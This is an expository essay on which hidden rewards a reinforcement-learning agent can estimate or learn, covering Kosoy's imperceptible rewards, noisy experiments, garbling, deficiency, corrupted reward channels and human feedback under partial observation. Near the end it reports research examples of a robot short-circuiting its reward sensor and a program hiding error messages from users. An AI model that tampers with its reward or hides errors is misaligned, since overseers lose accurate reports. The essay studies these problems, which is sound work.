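# Which reward functions an agent can learn from its own experiments when it cannot see the whole environment

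## When an agent cannot see its own reward

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial. On each round, the agent acts, the environment responds, and a number called the reward measures how well things are going. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over many rounds. The standard theory assumes that the agent sees its reward on every round, or can at least compute it from what it has seen so far.

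Many goals don't fit that assumption. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. If the donation works, a person Alice will never meet stays alive, but nothing in Dominica changes. Alice cares whether the donation saves a life, but she receives no signal when it does. Kosoy calls such a reward imperceptible.

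An agent can sometimes learn about a reward it cannot perceive. The Foundation pays for bed nets, and people can check how the nets are used. In Giving What We Can's *A spotlight on Against Malaria Foundation's Post-Distribution Survey (PDM) process* (2025), the Foundation explains that data collectors visit randomly selected households, typically 9, 18 and 27 months after a distribution, and check whether the nets are still there, whether people sleep under them and what condition they are in. A different team then revisits 5% of the households without knowing the earlier answers. These surveys give Alice evidence about what she cares about, though they don't show her the life she saved, and she could have paid for more of this evidence. The remaining questions are which hidden quantities an agent can investigate with such an experiment, and what it can do when no such experiment exists.

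### The basic terms

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an example that introduces most of the vocabulary. A robot moves along a corridor of four squares, the third of which is a goal. The *hidden state* is the condition of the environment, which the robot does not observe directly. Here it is the square the robot stands on. The robot's *actions* are EAST and WEST. Each moves the robot in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, but a robot that would hit the end of the corridor stays put. An *observation* is what the robot receives after acting. There are two, one for the goal square and one shared by the other three.

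The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far, such as "EAST, no goal, EAST, no goal". A *policy*, such as "go east until the goal appears", is a rule for choosing the next action from the history, possibly at random. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, consists of hidden states, actions, observations and the probabilities that link them. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

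A robot that knows all these probabilities can work out where it probably is. If it is equally likely to start on any of the three ordinary squares and moves east twice without seeing the goal, it is on the easternmost square with probability 0.736. A *reward function over hidden states* gives each state a number, for example 1 for the easternmost square and 0 for the others. The robot then receives a reward of 1 whenever it stands on that square, whether or not it knows it is there. Because rewards keep coming, they are summed using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this discounted sum equals the expected total reward for an agent whose run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, so a γ closer to 1 corresponds to a longer expected run.

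A *statistical experiment* is a procedure whose results have a definite probability distribution in each possible world, where a world is one complete way the environment might respond to actions. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) treats running a policy for a fixed number of steps as an experiment whose result is the history. In one of the paper's examples, a machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or switch on a display of random digits and colours. The odds of each digit and colour are known and are the same in every world, so the display produces a lot of data but no information about the alarm.

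An *unbiased estimate* is one whose average over many repetitions equals the true value, whichever world is the actual one. For example, suppose we want to estimate the share of households with a net hanging over a bed, among those that received nets. Choosing one of these households at random and recording 1 if a net hangs over a bed and 0 if not gives a very crude but unbiased estimate. A reward function is *estimable* when some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward of the state in which the experiment began. The definition specifies the starting state because an experiment takes time and can change the state.

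*Regret* is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knew the true environment from the start. If someone tries two routes to work for a month and then keeps to the faster one, their regret is the extra time they spent on the slower one. When an agent starts with probabilities for the possible worlds (a *prior*), its *Bayesian regret* is its average regret over those worlds, weighted by the prior.

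### Estimating, learning and acting well

"Finding out about a hidden reward" can mean three different things. An agent may want to estimate the reward of the present state, as the surveyors do when they count nets. It may want to learn how its actions affect reward, and Alice cannot learn the effect of her next donation from a count of hanging nets alone. Or it may want to act well, collecting nearly as much reward as an informed agent would, even after subtracting the reward it gave up by experimenting.

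Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting the others. If every world the agent considers possible has the same best action, the agent can act well without estimating anything. An agent with a perfect test of its present reward may still act badly, because the test takes time it could have used to earn reward. Viteri and colleagues similarly separate evidence from control. An agent that inspects their alarm machine permanently loses the display, but it can still work out the probabilities of what the display would have shown.

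A reward can be imperceptible even when the agent can see the whole state. Kosoy describes a robot that must sort balls into bins by weight. Some balls are solid gold and some are solid silver. The robot sees every ball, every bin and its own arm, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier. Until it runs an experiment that determines a ball's weight, it cannot tell what reward any arrangement of the balls would give.

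Alice and the sorting robot learn from their own trials, with no expert to copy. A large literature on inverse reinforcement learning deals with a different problem, in which an observer tries to recover a reward from somebody else's behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and infers what they value. The economist's data resemble the agent's in that they contain situations, choices and what happened next, but no rewards. However, the economist is watching people who already know what they want and act on it.

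### A reward that no experiment can reach

Kosoy's Example 1 shows how badly learning can fail even in a very small environment. The environment has three states: s₀, where the agent starts, is worth 1/2, s₋ is worth 0, and s₊ is worth 1. The agent has two actions, a₋ and a₊, and receives the same observation whatever it does. It knows all of this, including the worth of each state. It is uncertain only about which of two hypotheses about the actions' effects is true.

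| | a₊ leads to | a₋ leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis T₊ | s₊ (worth 1) | s₋ (worth 0) |
| Hypothesis T₋ | s₋ (worth 0) | s₊ (worth 1) |

The table holds from every state. The agent cannot get trapped, because one press of the right button takes it to the good state from anywhere. It can therefore press buttons for as long as it likes without lasting harm, unlike in the environments learning theorists usually worry about, where one early mistake can do permanent harm.

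The agent still learns nothing. Under any policy, each observation has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities with which the policy chose each action. That product does not involve T₊ or T₋, so every history is equally likely under both hypotheses, and an agent that starts by giving them even odds still gives them even odds after a million presses. Remembering its actions does not help. After pressing a₊, the agent knows it is in the state to which a₊ leads, but it cannot find out whether that state is worth 1 or 0.

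No unbiased estimate therefore exists. Suppose the agent has just pressed a₊ and estimates its present reward from its history. The estimate has the same average, m, under both hypotheses, but the true reward is 1 under T₊ and 0 under T₋. So the average is off by 1 − m under T₊ and by m under T₋. At least one of these errors is 1/2 or more, so no estimate has a smaller worst-case bias than always guessing 1/2.

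The agent also fails the other two demands. It cannot learn which button produces reward, and it cannot act well, because the best policy is to press a₊ for ever under T₊ and a₋ for ever under T₋. If the lamp flickered slightly more often in s₊ than in s₋, the agent could find out which button produces reward by pressing one button many times and counting the flickers. It could also find out from a record of an expert who knew the buttons and always pressed a₊.

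Kosoy argues that the reward here is unobservable, which is worse than being imperceptible. The model gives s₋ and s₊ different values although no experiment can distinguish them, as if Alice cared about the welfare of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affected nothing in the world. Kosoy proposes attaching rewards only to states defined by their observable consequences, which leads to what she calls instrumental reward functions. The same difficulty arises in monitored Markov decision processes, where a separate mechanism determines when the agent sees its reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classifies a problem as unsolvable when no single policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart.

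### The tempting repair

There is an obvious way to make the difficulty go away. The agent cannot see its reward, but it has a prior over the hypotheses and it remembers its history, so it can compute the expected value of the hidden reward given that history. Let it treat this number as its reward:

ER(history) = E[ R(present state) | history ]

The new reward depends only on what the agent has seen, so the agent always knows it, and the problem looks like ordinary reinforcement learning again.

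This is accepted practice in planning. Kaelbling and colleagues define the reward of a belief as the average of the states' rewards, weighted by the probability the agent gives each state. By this definition, the corridor robot would assign itself a reward of 0.736 after its two moves east. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that such an agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing" that it is in a good state. They answer that the beliefs come from a correct model of the environment, so they match the true probabilities and the agent can't increase its reward by wishful thinking.

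Donors do something similar. *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated as of December 2023 that averting one death costs roughly $3,000 to $8,000, depending on the location. Alice can use those figures to estimate that a gift of $4,000 averts between half a death and one and a third deaths on average, but she never learns who was saved.

The repair also preserves expected utility. For any policy, the average of ER over the histories it might produce equals the average of the true reward at every time step, because averaging conditional expectations gives the overall expectation. The expected discounted sums are therefore equal too. Given the same prior, a policy that is best under the repaired reward is also best under the true one, so the repaired reward is sufficient for choosing actions under fixed beliefs.

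The repair does not preserve regret. Regret compares the agent with a reference agent that knows the true environment, and the repair changes how much reward the reference agent can get. In Kosoy's description, the reference agent now knows how the environment responds to its actions but has to pretend not to know when it computes its reward.

Example 1 with an even prior makes this concrete. After every history the present state is worth 1/2 on average, so ER is 1/2 at every step, for every policy. The informed reference agent then earns

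1/2 · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1/2 · 1/(1−γ).

Under the true reward the same agent earns 1/2 in the starting state, presses the correct button, and receives 1 at every step from then on:

1/2 + (γ + γ² + …) = 1/2 + γ/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99 the two figures are 50 and 99.5. The uninformed agent earns 50 on average under either reward, whatever it does, so its regret is zero under the repaired reward but 49.5 when measured against the higher figure. In general, this second regret is γ/(2(1−γ)). Multiplying it by 1 − γ gives the loss per step, γ/2, which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. In a problem that an agent can learn, the loss per step should shrink towards zero as the agent's lifetime grows. Here the agent keeps losing about half of the available reward however long it lives, while its regret under the repaired reward stays at zero.

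An uneven prior makes the reference agent look stranger still. Say the prior gives T₊ a probability of 0.9. The repaired reward is then 0.9 after any press of a₊ and 0.1 after any press of a₋, since no observation ever moves the odds. Now tell the reference agent that T₋ is in fact true. It knows for certain that a₊ leads to the worthless state, and it presses a₊ anyway, because that is where the repaired reward is higher. A benchmark that behaves like this can't measure whether anyone has learned anything. (Kosoy adds a practical complaint: the repaired reward is a more complicated function than the original, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation to handle it.)

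The repair therefore works for choosing actions but not for judging whether an agent can learn a hidden reward. To judge that, one has to keep the true reward in the analysis and ask what experiments could reveal about it. Most of the work on this question consists of proofs, which establish what every agent can or cannot find out in any environment that meets the stated assumptions. Calculations on model environments give exact numbers for particular cases, and simulations show how much of what is possible in principle an actual learning program achieves.

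## Proofs about a single experiment, with and without noise

Suppose an agent has a single experiment and cannot control how it runs. The environment is in one of finitely many hidden states, the experiment has finitely many possible results, and the agent knows how likely each result is in each state. A few lines of algebra then show which rewards the agent can estimate. Kosoy's theorem about agents that choose their own experiments extends the same algebra. Most of the problems that noise can cause already appear in this simple case.

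### Rewards as weighted sums of columns

Write the probabilities in a matrix E, with one row for each hidden state s and one column for each result y. The entry E(s, y) is the probability of getting y when the state is s, so each row adds up to 1. To turn a result into an estimate, the agent fixes in advance a number v(y), the *score*, for each result. In state s the score averages

Σ_y E(s, y) · v(y).

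The estimate is unbiased when this average equals the reward R(s) in every state, which means the list of rewards is v(y₁) times the first column, plus v(y₂) times the second, and so on. So a reward function is estimable from this experiment exactly when it is a weighted sum of the columns, with the scores as weights. Picking scores at random would not make any more reward functions estimable, because only the average score for each result affects whether the estimate is unbiased.

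The *column space* is the set of all weighted sums of the columns. It contains every reward function, which makes every reward estimable, exactly when no row is a weighted sum of the other rows.

Xia (2025) applies the same criterion to the economics of pay in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*. In the paper, a firm cannot see what its worker achieved, so it pays according to a noisy performance measure. Payments replace the scores, and the column space contains every pattern of average pay across the true outcomes that the firm can create. Xia proves that the firm can use one measure to induce every action it could induce with another, whatever the worker's costs, exactly when the first measure's column space contains the second's.

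Now take a box that is in one of three conditions. An agent that looks at it once hears either a beep or nothing.

| Condition of the box | Beep | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quiet | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the agent scores a beep as a and silence as b, its average score is 0.9a + 0.1b for a loud box, 0.5a + 0.5b for a middle one and 0.1a + 0.9b for a quiet one. The middle box's average is always halfway between the other two. From one look, the agent can therefore estimate a reward only if its middle value is the average of its outer values. It can estimate every such reward. For example, if the loud, middle and quiet boxes have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the agent can score a beep as 1.125 and silence as −0.125.

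This limit holds even though the agent can distinguish any two of the conditions. If it knew that the box was either loud or middle, each beep would be evidence for "loud". The problem arises when all three conditions are possible, because a middle box behaves exactly like a box chosen by coin toss from a loud one and a quiet one. If an agent starts with equal probabilities for the three conditions and hears a beep, it raises "loud" from 1/3 to 0.6, lowers "quiet" to 0.07, and leaves "middle" at 1/3. Silence instead raises "quiet" to 0.6 and lowers "loud" to 0.07, again leaving "middle" at 1/3.

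More boxes don't help if the agent looks at each one only once. About half will beep whether the warehouse holds only middle boxes or half loud and half quiet ones, and no statistic of the beeps can tell the two warehouses apart.

The agent therefore cannot learn the reward "1 in the middle condition, otherwise 0". Whatever scores it uses, its average in the middle condition is halfway between its averages in the outer two. If both outer averages are below 1/2, the middle average is also below 1/2, when it should be 1. The worst-case bias is therefore at least 1/2, as in Kosoy's Example 1, where the agent observed nothing.

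A second look changes this, provided that the box stays in the same condition and that the two results are independent once the condition is fixed. The probabilities for the number of beeps are then:

| Condition of the box | Two beeps | One beep | No beeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Quiet | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The middle row is no longer the average of the other two. A coin toss between a loud box and a quiet box usually produces two matching results, while a middle box produces a mixed pair half the time. To estimate the reward for the middle condition, the agent scores 2.5625 for exactly one beep and −0.5625 for anything else:

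- Loud: 0.18 × 2.5625 − 0.82 × 0.5625 = 0.46125 − 0.46125 = 0
- Middle: 0.50 × 2.5625 − 0.50 × 0.5625 = 1.28125 − 0.28125 = 1
- Quiet: the same sum as for the loud box, so 0

Every other reward is estimable too. Let p be the probability of a beep. A score of 1 for every result averages 1, a score of 1 for a beep on the first look averages p, and a score of 1 for two beeps averages p². Weighted sums of 1, p and p² can take any values at three different values of p, so they can match any three rewards. More generally, the average score from n independent looks is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so k conditions with different beep probabilities need at most k − 1 looks.

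Each of these estimates is unreliable on its own. The score for a middle box is too high or too low by 1.56, and the reward is only 1. But the agent can now solve the warehouse problem by looking twice at each of 10,000 boxes and averaging the scores. This estimates the share of middle boxes with a standard error of at most 0.016.

Everything here depends on the second look giving the agent new information about the box. If the first look resets the box, or if the beeper sticks and repeats its first result, the agent learns no more from two looks than from one.

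### Correcting for known noise

Suppose a sensor reports whether a state is good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and errs with probability ε in either state. An agent that counts each "good" reading as 1 and each "bad" reading as 0 gets an average of 1 − ε in the good state and ε in the bad one. Both averages are off by ε, and collecting more readings doesn't reduce this error.

If the agent knows ε, it can solve the two equations for unbiased scores:

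- score for "bad": −ε/(1 − 2ε)
- score for "good": (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

These scores average ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε) = 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, where the two terms cancel. The noise also gives the score variance, which is its average squared distance from the true reward. The two scores lie 1/(1 − 2ε) apart and the agent gets the wrong one with probability ε, so the variance is ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)².

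| Error rate ε | Score for "bad" | Score for "good" | Variance | Readings needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 45 |
| 0.45 | −4.5 | 5.5 | 24.75 | 2,475 |
| 0.5 | none | none | none | no number is enough |

At ε = 0.5 the two rows of the matrix are identical, so every score has the same average in both states, and the agent can estimate only a reward that doesn't depend on the state. Above 0.5 the correction works again, so a sensor that is wrong 80% of the time is just as useful as one that is wrong 20% of the time, as long as the agent knows which one it has.

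In machine learning, *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) applies a version of this correction to programs that learn to classify from examples that are sometimes mislabelled. The goal is to minimise the program's *loss*, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but the program can compute the loss only against the corrupted labels. When a label flips with known probability σ, the paper replaces the loss with (loss − σ)/(1 − 2σ). This turns losses of 0 and 1 into the sensor's two scores, and the average corrected loss on the corrupted labels equals the average true loss on the clean ones. If the two kinds of label flip at different rates, the correction fails when the rates add up to 1.

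Van Rooyen and Williamson call noise *reconstructible* when some linear map undoes it. An agent with one particular reward doesn't need the noise to be reconstructible. For example, one look at the box is not reconstructible, but an agent can still use it to estimate rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

They also show that reconstructible noise leaves the rate of learning alone: the bound on the program's excess loss still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n examples, only with a larger constant in front. This gives them a shopping rule, which is to buy first the data with the lowest product of price and squared largest corrected loss. Applied to the sensors, whose largest scores are 1.33 and 5.5, the rule would make readings with 45% errors worth buying only if they cost less than a seventeenth as much as readings with 20% errors. An agent that cares about the variance of its estimate should be stingier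 and hold out for a fifty-sixth. (The shopping rule comes from an upper bound that uses the largest possible score, while the variance takes account of how often each score occurs.)

Wrong readings do far more harm than missing ones. Suppose a sensor shows the correct state 10% of the time and a blank otherwise. The agent can score 5.5 for "good", −4.5 for "bad" and 0.5 for a blank, which is unbiased with a variance of 2.25. Now suppose the sensor reports the result of a coin toss instead of each blank, without marking it as a toss. The sensor is then wrong 45% of the time, and the variance rises to 24.75. It still detects the state 10% of the time, but the agent needs eleven times as many readings for the same precision because it can't tell the real ones from the coin tosses.

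### When one experiment can replace another

Replacing blanks with coin tosses is an example of *garbling*, which means altering an experiment's result at random without looking at the state. In matrix terms, E′ is a garbling of E when E′ = EG, where G(y, z) is the probability of changing result y into z. The entries of G are therefore never negative, and each row adds up to 1.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, state David Blackwell's standard theorem about garbling for finite experiments: E′ is a garbling of E exactly when an agent does at least as well with E as with E′ in every decision problem, whatever its prior and its payoffs. One direction is easy, because an agent with E can garble its own results and then do whatever it would have done with E′. The other direction is surprising, because it means that if E′ is *not* a garbling of E, E′ is the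 better experiment for some decision. As Blackwell (1953) recounts in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Sherman and Stein had already proved the equivalence for experiments with finitely many results. Blackwell gave a new proof without that restriction.

For estimating rewards, the easy direction is enough. If scores v on the garbled results give an unbiased estimate, then R = E′v = E(Gv), so the scores Gv on the original results give one too. Garbling therefore never makes a new reward estimable. It doesn't improve precision either, because Gv replaces each random score with its average, and averaging cannot raise the variance. For example, in the coin-toss version of the sensor with blanks, a blank would have scored 5.5 or −4.5 with equal probability, which average to the 0.5 that the agent gives a blank.

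The converse fails. Sensors with error rates of 0.2 and 0.45 have the same column space, so an agent can estimate the same rewards with either. But nobody can turn the worse sensor into the better one, because the matrix G that does this would have to keep a reading of "good" with probability 3.5 and change a reading of "bad" to "good" with probability −2.5. Xia's theorem about column spaces allows G to have any numbers as entries, while Blackwell's requires probabilities. This is why the column criterion determines what an agent can estimate but not how many readings it will need.

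*Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) examines the same gap between what is possible and what is affordable. In it, a firm hires an expert to investigate something whose true value nobody will know for years, and pays the expert according to early, noisy data. If no row of the data's matrix is a weighted sum of the others, the firm can motivate any feasible investigation, however noisy the data, but the cost can grow without limit as the noise grows.

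One way to make the comparison sensitive to noise is to keep the scores between 0 and 1. This shrinks the set of rewards the agent can estimate. The average score in the good state can exceed the average in the bad state by at most 0.6 with the 20% sensor, and by at most 0.1 with the 45% sensor. The agent can still use the 20% sensor to estimate every reward it can estimate with the 45% sensor, but the reverse is no longer true.

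These smaller sets have a meaning of their own: comparing them is the same as comparing experiments over all decisions between two options. To see why, let the options be "act" and "pass", and let v(y) be the probability that the agent acts after result y. This is a number between 0 and 1, so it is also a legitimate score, and its average in state s is the probability of acting in s. If p(s) is the prior and d(s) is what the agent gains by acting rather than passing, its expected gain is

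Σ_s p(s) · d(s) · (Ev)(s).

Choosing a decision rule therefore amounts to choosing a reward function Ev from the bounded set. If the set for E contains the set for E′, then for any rule based on E′, an agent with E can choose a rule that yields the same gain.

Conversely, suppose some r belongs to the set for E′ but not to the set for E. The set for E is convex and closed, so there are weights w(s) for which Σ_s w(s)r(s) is larger than the same sum for every member of that set. In the two-option problem with an even prior and d(s) proportional to w(s), the agent then does strictly better with E′ than with E. So the set for E contains the set for E′ exactly when E is at least as good as E′ in every two-option problem.

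Xia traces this criterion to Blackwell's 1953 paper, which introduced comparisons over decisions with a fixed number of options. Blackwell showed that with only two hidden states, all of these comparisons agree with garbling. With three or more states they can disagree, because one experiment can do at least as well as another in every two-option decision but worse in some decision with more options. Xia shows that they still agree when no column of either matrix is a weighted sum of that matrix's other columns.

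Exact garbling is a lot to ask, and most pairs of experiments don't stand in that relation in either direction. Lucien Le Cam's *deficiency* measures how close one comes. In the notation of Viteri and colleagues, the deficiency from E to a target experiment T is

δ(E, T) = inf_G sup_s ½ Σ_z |(EG)(s, z) − T(s, z)|.

The sum is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The deficiency is the distance between T and the best possible garbling of E, in the state where they differ most. If some garbling of E reproduces T exactly, the deficiency is 0.

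Deficiency limits the bias from running E in place of T. Suppose the agent has an unbiased estimate based on T, with scores between m and M. It runs E instead, garbles the result to resemble a result of T, and applies the same scores. The average scores under two distributions at distance δ differ by at most (M − m)δ, so the substitution adds at most that much bias.

In the box example, the agent tries to imitate two looks with one. Its best imitation after a beep is to report "two beeps" with probability 0.69 and "one beep" with probability 0.31. After silence, it is to report "no beeps" with probability 0.69 and "one beep" with probability 0.31. This imitation is off by 0.19 in every condition, so the deficiency is 0.19. The scores for the middle-condition reward span 3.125, which allows a bias of up to 0.59. An agent that applies those scores to the imitated results reaches this limit,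 because its estimate averages 0.41 whatever it heard, which is 0.59 too low when the box is in the middle condition. For this reward, the agent would do better to ignore the box and always guess 1/2, which has a worst-case bias of 0.5. The advantage of deficiency is that one number covers every reward and every set of scores.

For decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, Viteri and colleagues also note that replacing T by its imitation lowers the best expected payoff by at most the deficiency. This bound is tight. *Asymptotic equivalence for nonparametric regression with dependent errors* (2021) describes deficiency as exactly the largest extra loss, over all losses between 0 and 1, that a statistician must accept in some possible world when using one experiment in place of the other. *Comparison of quantum binary experiments* (2011) uses a version of deficiency for decisions with a fixed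 number of options k to compare families of quantum states, with one state for each possible world.

### When the agent does not know how its signal errs

All of this assumes that the agent knows the matrix. If the agent is unsure about the noise, the matrix needs a separate row for every combination of state and noise, and the estimate has to be right for every combination.

An agent can sometimes cope with not knowing its sensor's exact error rate. Suppose the rate is either 0.1 or 0.2. The probability of reading "good" is then 0.9 or 0.8 in the good state and 0.1 or 0.2 in the bad one. No score based on a single reading averages 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state at both error rates. But the four probabilities can be treated like four conditions of the box, so three independent readings of the same state, at the same error rate, are enough for an unbiased estimate. Even with one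 reading, an agent that corrects as if the error rate were 0.15 is off by only 0.07 on average.

Now suppose the sensor's error rate could be either 0.2 or 0.8. A good state reads "good" 80% of the time if the error rate is 0.2, and so does a bad state if the error rate is 0.8. These two cases have opposite rewards but produce the same distribution of readings, so the agent cannot tell them apart however many readings it takes.

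The agent needs a test case, which is a state it already knows to be good. It can point the sensor at that state first, then at the unknown state, and check whether the two readings match. For either error rate, they match with probability 0.68 if the unknown state is good, because both readings are right or both are wrong, and with probability 0.32 if it is bad. A score of 1.89 for a match and −0.89 for a mismatch is therefore unbiased, to within rounding, and the agent never has to learn which sensor it has.

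In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study the harshest form of the problem. Their agent sees its state and a displayed reward, but the display is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Averaging repeated readings doesn't help, because the sensor shows the maximum every time.

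The impossibility theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that any true rewards and any corruption are possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward r has reward 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the displayed rewards stay the same. Suppose that over t steps in the first world the best policy would earn M, the worst would earn m, and the agent earns G. In the mirror world the agent sees the same displayed rewards and behaves in the same way, so it earns t − G, while the best policy there earns t − m. Its regret is therefore M − G in the first world and G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so the agent's regret is at least half of M − m in one of the two worlds. The largest M − m in any world is the worst-case regret of the worst policy, so every policy has at least half that worst-case regret.

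Everitt and colleagues rightly find this unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the displayed reward has no connection with the true reward. The theorem rules out a method that works whatever the corruption, so an agent needs some assumption about how its signal fails. They point out that all their examples violate the obvious assumption, that the displayed reward is never off by more than a small amount, since a corrupt state can display the maximum reward when its true reward is zero.

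They assume instead that only a few states are corrupt. That assumption alone doesn't prevent large losses, even in an easy environment where the agent can reach any state, stay there as long as it likes, and find high rewards in many places. They construct a case with n states that may be corrupt, at most two of which are, in which an agent can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The result covers both an agent that maximises the displayed reward and a Bayesian agent that treats the display only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. After visiting every state, the Bayesian agent settles in the one that looks best under its prior. In another possible world with the same displays, that state has the lowest true reward and a different state has the highest, and the agent can never observe anything that distinguishes the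 two worlds. This is a worst case, and the agent's Bayesian regret can still be small if its prior gives that other world very little probability.

The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in another one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation can contradict a false one. With what Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback, an agent in one state receives a report on the reward of another, randomly chosen state. Their examples include stories about what people value and occasional careful evaluations by a human supervisor. The crucial assumption is that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on which state the report is about.

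The smallest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In both states it receives the same report, that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The report could be false only if both states were corrupt, so the agent can believe it. An ordinary agent, which sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, can rule out only that the true rewards are 1 and 0.

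In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward when it can observe that state either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, by majority vote. Two reports were enough in the small example because they agreed; if they had differed, the agent would have needed a third. If every state meets this condition and there are no traps, even an agent that wanders at random learns all the rewards in finite expected time, and the Bayesian agent's loss per step then shrinks to zero.

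The guarantee on time is very weak. For random wandering, the bound is 4D·|A|^(2D)·|S|³ steps, where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the best route. With 10 states, 4 actions and D = 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored deliberately would be much faster, but the theorem is about what the agent can learn given enough time.

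I'd put more weight on the assumption about where corruption comes from than on the number of steps.

 

A majority vote removes errors that depend on where an observer is, but not an error that every observer shares. Similarly, in the bed-net surveys, a second team that revisits households can catch the first team's mistakes, but not a false answer that a household gives to both teams. Everitt and colleagues concede that a supervisor who consistently misjudges some situations probably needs a different analysis. They also concede that without a limit on corruption, the agent cannot distinguish honest reports from reports that are all false in a consistent way.

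### Feedback from a person with a partial view

A similar linear condition determines what an agent can learn from a person who sees only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program infers what people want from their choices between pairs of its behaviours. The person sees only observations, forms beliefs about the sequence of states behind them, and tends to prefer the behaviour with the higher expected total reward under those beliefs. The matrix B contains these beliefs, with one row per observation sequence and one column per state sequence, and the vector G lists the total reward of each state sequence. Even with unlimited feedback and full knowledge of B, the program learns only BG, the expected total reward for each observation sequence, up to a constant. It can determine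 G, up to that constant, exactly when every nonzero total-reward function that a reward on states could produce has a nonzero average under at least one row of B.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the program installs software and can hide its error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the program was hiding errors, so the feedback determines only a weighted average of the rewards for those two outcomes. The program may then infer that hiding errors is valuable, even if its model of the user's beliefs is perfect. In another example, where the program chooses how much detail to log, the condition holds and the feedback determines the total reward. They also prove that when the condition holds, a small enough error in the program's model of the user's beliefs causes only a small error in the total reward it infers.

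## Proofs about rewards defined by what the agent can test

The beeping box came with a table of probabilities that specified what "loud", "middle" and "quiet" meant. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such table. It is still learning how the hidden states respond to its actions, so it can't yet predict from a state's name what would happen there. Kosoy therefore describes a state by the observations the agent would get from it, and proves which rewards for states described this way an agent can estimate by experiment.

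### The trouble with names

Swapping the names s₊ and s₋ in hypothesis T₊ of Example 1 gives T₋. So the two hypotheses describe the same machine under different names, and the reward of 1 is assigned by name.

Names that the agent can see don't solve the problem, because the sorting robot can't infer anything about weight from "gold" and "silver" until it has tested some balls.

Kosoy's replacement is the *instrumental state*, which lists the probabilities of observations under every way the agent could act from now on. Two hidden states that give the same probabilities whatever the agent does are the same instrumental state, even if a model has different labels for them. Example 1 therefore has only one instrumental state, so any reward that depends only on the instrumental state is constant there.

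### Building states out of predictions

The construction builds states for each horizon, the number of steps ahead that a state covers. With a horizon of zero there is nothing to predict, so there is a single state.

A simple example with a horizon of one step is a machine with two buttons and a lamp that either lights or stays dark after each press. Its state is fully described by p_L, the probability that the lamp lights if the left button is pressed next, and p_R, the same probability for the right button. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible states fill a square. The corners of the square are the four deterministic machines, in which neither button lights the lamp, both do, only the left does, or only the right does.

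The centre of the square stands for several machines. One lights its lamp at random half the time. Another was picked by coin toss from "neither works" and "both work", and a third was picked by coin toss from "only the left works" and "only the right works". In all three cases, the lamp lights with probability 1/2 whichever button the agent presses. An agent that gets only one press can't tell these cases apart, and the theory treats them as one state. With a single button, this ambiguity would disappear because the state would be an ordinary probability distribution over observations, which can be written as a mixture of certainties in only one way.

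A state with a longer horizon lists, for each action, the probability of each observation and the shorter-horizon state that follows it. A state covering two presses of the machine contains ten numbers: one probability for each button, and two more for each of the four combinations of button and result. A state covering ten presses contains 699,050 numbers, which is impractical to write out, but the proofs only require that the state exists.

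For those proofs, it matters that Kosoy's definition stores each follow-up state multiplied by the probability of the observation that leads to it. Suppose a coin toss picks between a machine whose lamp always lights and one whose lamp never does. Once the agent has seen the lamp light, it knows which machine it has, so a half-and-half average of what the two machines would do next gives the wrong prediction. The products avoid this error because they are built from probabilities of whole sequences of events, which average correctly when a machine is picked at random.

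She uses this definition to prove that any two different states produce different distributions of histories under at least one policy, so the theory never distinguishes states that the agent couldn't. She also proves that the weighted average of two states behaves, under every policy, exactly like a lottery between them with those weights.

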